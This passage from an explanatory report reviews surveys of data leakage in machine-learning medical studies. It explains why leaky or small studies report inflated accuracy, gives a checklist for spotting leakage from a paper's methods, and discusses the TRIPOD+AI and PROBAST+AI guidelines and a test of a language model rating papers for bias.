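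In the widest count, which covers all of science, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields (*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*). Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024.

| Survey | Field | Papers | What the reviewers counted | Result |
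|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | Phones and wearable sensors | 62 | How the papers split their data | 28 by record, 34 by subject |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Deep learning on EEG | 63 | How the papers split their data | 39 by segment, 17 by subject, 3 both ways, 4 unclear |
| Racz and Csukly | EEG in schizophrenia | 95, with 119 tests | Leakage through the split or feature selection | 74 tests with leakage, 25 without, 20 unclear |
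| *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* | Deep learning in Alzheimer's disease | 44 | Leakage, external validation and control of confounders | 2 met all three criteria |
| Tabashum and colleagues | Parkinson's disease | 113 | Use of a held-out test set | 74 had one |
| Pinto Neto and Pinho | Parkinson's disease | 264 | Risk of bias and external validation | 259 at high risk, 20 externally validated |
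| Princeton University | 30 fields of science | Not always given | Leakage of any kind | 648 papers affected |

These results can't be averaged, because the reviewers counted different things. The 74 Parkinson's papers with a held-out test set may still have included the same people in both the training and test data. Only 21 of the 113 papers used what Tabashum and colleagues call "stratified or subject-wise" cross-validation, and stratifying alone doesn't keep a subject's records in the same fold. Five papers used nested cross-validation.

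Pinto Neto and Pinho rated a paper at high risk of bias if it failed any one of several questions, including whether the researchers had tested the model on an outside group, so not all of the 259 papers with this rating had leakage. Without the question about outside testing, 215 papers (81 percent) were still at high risk. With the sample size question also removed, 119 (45 percent) were.

Of the 44 studies in the Alzheimer's review, only seven had external validation, and only eight fully adjusted for confounders such as age, sex and scanner. The review rated 27 studies as low risk for leakage, 11 as moderate risk because their descriptions were ambiguous, and six as high risk.

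In 2020, Wen and colleagues surveyed papers that used deep learning on Alzheimer's scans and concluded that more than half might have had leakage.

### Unclear papers and unusual samples

The share of papers with leakage depends heavily on how reviewers count unclear ones. Saeb and colleagues left them out. Brookshire and colleagues counted a paper as splitting by segment if it divided recordings into segments and didn't mention keeping each subject's segments in the same set. They applied the same rule to seizure detectors trained separately for each patient, where having the patient in both the training and test sets can be legitimate. Their 39 papers may therefore include some with valid splits.

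For schizophrenia, 62 percent of tests had leakage if all the unclear ones were sound, and 79 percent if none were. For Alzheimer's disease, the figures are 14 and 39 percent. Assuming unclear papers are sound is probably too generous, because mean accuracy in the Alzheimer's review was 78.5 percent in the low-risk studies, 91.3 percent in the unclear ones and 97.1 percent in the high-risk ones.

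The lower share in Alzheimer's disease may partly reflect the type of data. Most of those studies used brain scans, often as whole three-dimensional images, and a person with only one record can't be in both the training and the test data. The review also excluded papers that described their methods too briefly to assess.

It reports that high-risk studies fell from two thirds of the total in 2016–2019 to less than 10 percent in 2022–2023. This is encouraging, but the earlier figure is based on only three studies.

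None of the surveys used a random sample of its field:

- Saeb and colleagues searched for titles containing words such as "wearable" or "smartphone" and screened the first 200 of 369 results.
- Brookshire and colleagues describe their search as non-exhaustive, but they list every paper with its rating, so readers can check them.
- Racz and Csukly took their papers from five earlier reviews. Of the 95 papers, 43 analysed the same public recordings of 28 people.
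- Pinto Neto and Pinho chose up to 50 papers for most types of data, ranked by citations per year. They compared the abstracts with those of 1,669 papers they had left out, and the median of the highest accuracy reported was similar, at 96.7 and 95.8 percent. The abstracts couldn't show whether the risk of bias was similar too.

The Princeton list has a different limitation, because it includes only surveys that found errors. Across the 20 surveys for which the list gives the number of papers examined, 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent, were affected. Among surveys of at least 50 papers, the share ranges from 15 percent in one on neuroimaging to 91 percent in one on law. Some of the affected papers had no separate test data, which is a cruder mistake than splitting by record.

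The 55 percent probably overstates the rate for science as a whole, because it leaves out surveys that found no problems. Nobody has checked most papers, so the total of 648 is certainly too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call a total of about 650 a likely "vast underestimate" in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking each other's work.

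External validation is rare in every survey that counted it. Surveys found it in the seven Alzheimer's studies and 20 Parkinson's studies, and *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* found it in three of 44 studies. Ten of the 20 Parkinson's studies reported scores that can be compared between their own data and the outside data. The score fell on the outside data in eight of them, by as much as 29 percentage points, and rose slightly in two.

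Citation counts don't help to identify a sound paper. In the survey by Saeb and colleagues, papers that split their data by record had a median of 9 citations, and those that split by subject had a median of 10.5.

### Higher scores in papers with leakage

Papers with leakage report better results. Saeb and colleagues could extract an accuracy from 47 of the 62 papers they reviewed. The median error was 5.6 percent with a record-wise split and 13.0 percent with a subject-wise split. In schizophrenia, median accuracy was 97 percent for tests with leakage and 86 percent for tests without it.

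Such differences could have other causes, because the two groups of papers also used different data and models. Racz and Csukly therefore looked for papers that had tried both splits on the same dataset. In the seven comparisons they found, average accuracy fell from 99 percent with a record-wise split to 88 percent with a subject-wise one.

They also ran their own tests on three public EEG datasets, with three kinds of model: a network pretrained on photographs, an ensemble of decision trees, and an EEG foundation model. The record-wise split raised accuracy in all nine combinations. The increase ranged from 4 to 33 points, so readers can't correct a suspect score by subtracting a standard amount.

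The increase was largest for the decision trees on the dataset of 28 people that many papers use. The trees were 97 percent accurate with a record-wise split and 65 percent accurate with a subject-wise split.

### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Models usually improve with more training data, so larger studies should report higher accuracy. Published studies often show the opposite. In the 55 autism studies that Vabalas and colleagues reviewed, accuracy fell clearly as the number of subjects grew. In 2021 Visar Berisha and colleagues described the same pattern in studies of models that recognise cognitive impairment from speech.

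In Parkinson's disease research, smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy, but the pattern is weak. Across 209 studies, Pinto Neto and Pinho found a rank correlation of −0.22 between accuracy and sample size, where −1 would mean that every larger study reported a lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.39 for EEG but +0.18 for brain imaging.

Leakage can produce this pattern, because a model can recognise individuals more easily in a small group. But selective publication can also produce it without leakage. Suppose every research team has a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent, tests it properly on equal numbers of patients and controls, and publishes only if the result is significantly better than guessing (*p* below 0.05 in a one-sided test).

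| Test subjects | Correct diagnoses needed | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 78% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 63% |
| 500 | 269 | Nearly all | 60% |

A team with 20 test subjects can publish only if it is lucky enough to score at least 75 percent, while a team with 500 can publish almost any result it is likely to get. Published accuracy therefore falls from 78 to 60 percent as study size increases, even though every model is equally good and every test is sound.

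Small studies may also have easier tasks. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* reviewed 37 studies, the largest with 192 people, and found accuracies of up to 100 percent. It describes data leakage and spectrum effects as "ubiquitous". A spectrum effect arises when the people in a study are easier to tell apart than those a doctor would need to diagnose.

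One result from the Parkinson's review suggests that the method of testing affects the correlation. It was −0.38 in studies that relied mainly on cross-validation and −0.01 in those that used a single split into training and test data. Selective publication should affect both kinds of study, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. Choosing features or settings on the same folds that provide the final score would explain it better. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, though, and Pinto Neto and Pinho treat the result as one indicator among several.

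### Judging a paper without its data

Most of the information a reader needs is in the methods section and the tables of results.

1. Count the people in each group. Even this can be impossible, because 46 of the 264 Parkinson's studies gave only the number of recordings, images or signals. The size of the smaller group matters most, since it limits how precisely the study can measure sensitivity or specificity.

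2. Find out what the researchers divided. "Leave-one-subject-out" or a statement that no test subject was in the training data settles the matter. "Ten-fold cross-validation", "stratified" and "held-out test set" do not, because all three can describe a split by record. If the paper says that the researchers randomly divided the segments, slices or images, it almost certainly describes a record-wise split.

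3. Compare the number of folds with the number of people. If there are more folds than subjects, the split can't have been subject-wise, which is one of the rules Saeb and colleagues used to classify papers. More folds than people in the smaller group is also suspicious, as in the voice study with ten folds and only eight healthy people.

4. Check whether the score counts people or records. With 28 people, accuracy can change only in steps of 1/28, or 3.6 percentage points, so the highest possible value below 100 percent is 96.4. The 99.29 percent in the EEG study by Bera and colleagues therefore has to be a share of records. Averages over repeated tests can take other values, but a table of correct and incorrect diagnoses that adds up to thousands in a study of 28 people is also counting records.

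5. Look for anything the researchers did before the split. Selecting features by their difference between patients and controls is the most serious case, and Racz and Csukly found leakage through feature selection in 34 of their 95 papers. Adding altered copies or artificial records before the split is another warning sign. Filtering one recording, or converting one segment into an image, is harmless at any point because it uses no other data.

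6. Look for how the researchers chose the settings, when they stopped training and how many models they tried. Of the 113 Parkinson's papers that Tabashum and colleagues read, 44 didn't report how or whether the researchers had tuned the model. The best of many results on the same test subjects is probably too high.

7. Check where the patients and controls came from, and whether an "external" test is really external. Pinto Neto and Pinho describe a study of blood serum whose external test set was just a part of the same group of people that the researchers had set aside.

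The answers usually show whether a paper's risk of leakage is low, moderate or high. The risk is low if the paper states that all of a subject's records stayed in the same set and that feature selection, tuning and augmentation used only training data. It is moderate if the description is ambiguous, as when researchers report an 80/20 split without saying what they split. It is high if the researchers split the data by segment or slice instead of by subject, used the test subjects' diagnoses to select features, or had no separate test data.

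Some schemes for rating EEG studies also mark a paper down if the researchers computed features or images before dividing the data. This is a reasonable warning sign, because researchers with a folder of several thousand images may well divide them by image instead of by person. But if they kept all of each person's images in the same set, it makes no difference whether they computed the images before or after dividing the data.

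In an invented paper, researchers recorded EEG from 20 patients and 20 controls for five minutes each and cut the recordings into 6,000 two-second segments. They computed 300 features, kept the 30 that differed most between the groups, and then ran 50-fold cross-validation. The accuracy was 99.6 percent.

A reader can find three problems without seeing the data. There are 50 folds but only 40 people, so the split must have been by segment. With 40 people, accuracy can only be a multiple of 2.5 percent, so 99.6 percent is the share of segments classified correctly. The researchers also chose the features before they split the data. The paper is therefore at high risk of leakage, and its score provides almost no information about how the model would do on new patients. The model might still be useful, but showing that would require a new test.

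A low rating is less conclusive than a high one. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers that used machine learning to predict civil wars and found leakage in all of them. According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have discovered these errors by reading the papers. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

### Public datasets of unknown origin

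Researchers sometimes can't answer these questions either, because they downloaded the data and don't know where it came from. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies, 161 didn't state how doctors had diagnosed the patients. Many of these used public repositories that don't document this. Twenty-seven studies used datasets from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data.

Several of these studies used Kaggle collections of brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people, and reported accuracies of 98.5 to 99.1 percent. Pinto Neto and Pinho doubt these results because the origin and labels of the scans are poorly documented. If someone had assembled such a collection from three sources, one for each group, a network could score this well by recognising differences in scanners or image processing.

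Researchers can't split a dataset by subject if it has no subject codes, as with the 6,400 dementia slices that Deenadayalan and colleagues examined. Researchers can still remove duplicates and test the model on better-documented data, but they can't repair the original test.

Even when public data are well documented, some methods will do well by chance if many teams use the same dataset, as with the 43 papers on the same 28 people. Racz and Csukly call this "dataset decay". Agreement between such papers is also weak evidence that a finding holds more widely, because they share patients and controls.

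### Reporting guidelines

Two guidelines address many of these points. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it explain their sample size, how they used the data to develop and evaluate the model, and how they tuned the settings. They also report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis and whether the code is available. An author could still write "we used 80 percent of the data for training" and believe that this describes the split adequately.

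PROBAST+AI, a tool published in 2025 for assessing such papers, has separate questions about how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it. This separation matters for the Parkinson's figures because Pinto Neto and Pinho used an adapted version of the older PROBAST tool, in which a missing external test was enough to put the whole study at high risk.

The older tool includes a question about whether a study had a reasonable number of participants but doesn't define reasonable, so Pinto Neto and Pinho wrote their own rule. They judged a sample too small if it had fewer than 50 people or fewer than 20 in the smaller group. For deep networks trained directly on signals or images, they required 500 people. By this rule, 162 of the 264 studies were too small, and another 57 couldn't be judged. They chose the threshold of 500 themselves, but the number of studies judged too small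 would have been similar with a threshold of 250 (155 studies) or 1,000 (167 studies).

Different assessors mostly reach the same verdict with such a tool, though often for different reasons. When the two reviewers independently rated 31 of the studies, they agreed on the overall risk for 30 but gave exactly the same answer to only 53 percent of the individual questions, partly because many disagreements were between "no" and "probably no".

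There is little evidence so far that the guidelines have changed what researchers report. The papers that Pinto Neto and Pinho selected for full reading had a median publication year of 2025, after TRIPOD+AI came out. Many of those in the final review still lacked basic information such as the number of people studied. This doesn't show how many authors tried to follow the checklist, or whether those who did wrote better papers.

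Other researchers have proposed shorter forms that focus on leakage. Racz and Csukly offer a checklist for brain-recording studies that covers how the researchers divided the data, selected features and tuned the model. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" in which researchers argue, step by step, that their test has no leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that others can verify these arguments only if they can rerun the analysis.

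### Automated checks of papers

In the Parkinson's review, Pinto Neto and Pinho also tested whether a language model could do some of this reading. They gave gemma4:26b an extract from each paper, had it answer 22 questions about the risk of bias, and then checked its answers against the papers. For the 257 studies they could compare, 64 percent of the model's answers matched the final answers, but the overall ratings matched in only 45 percent of studies.

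The model and the reviewers agreed least on how the studies had analysed their data, mainly because of the questions about external validation and sample size. The model was at a disadvantage because it saw at most 8,000 characters of each paper, usually without the tables of results, and because the reviewers later changed their rule for judging sample size. But the reviewers were checking the model's answers and may have accepted some that they wouldn't have given themselves, which would have raised agreement. A stronger model that reads whole papers might do much better.

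A simpler program extracted the number of people from each paper and applied the rule for sample size. Its mistakes tended to make samples look large enough. The reviewers reread 71 papers in which a single wrong number would have changed the rating. They corrected 29 of the ratings, making 27 of them stricter.
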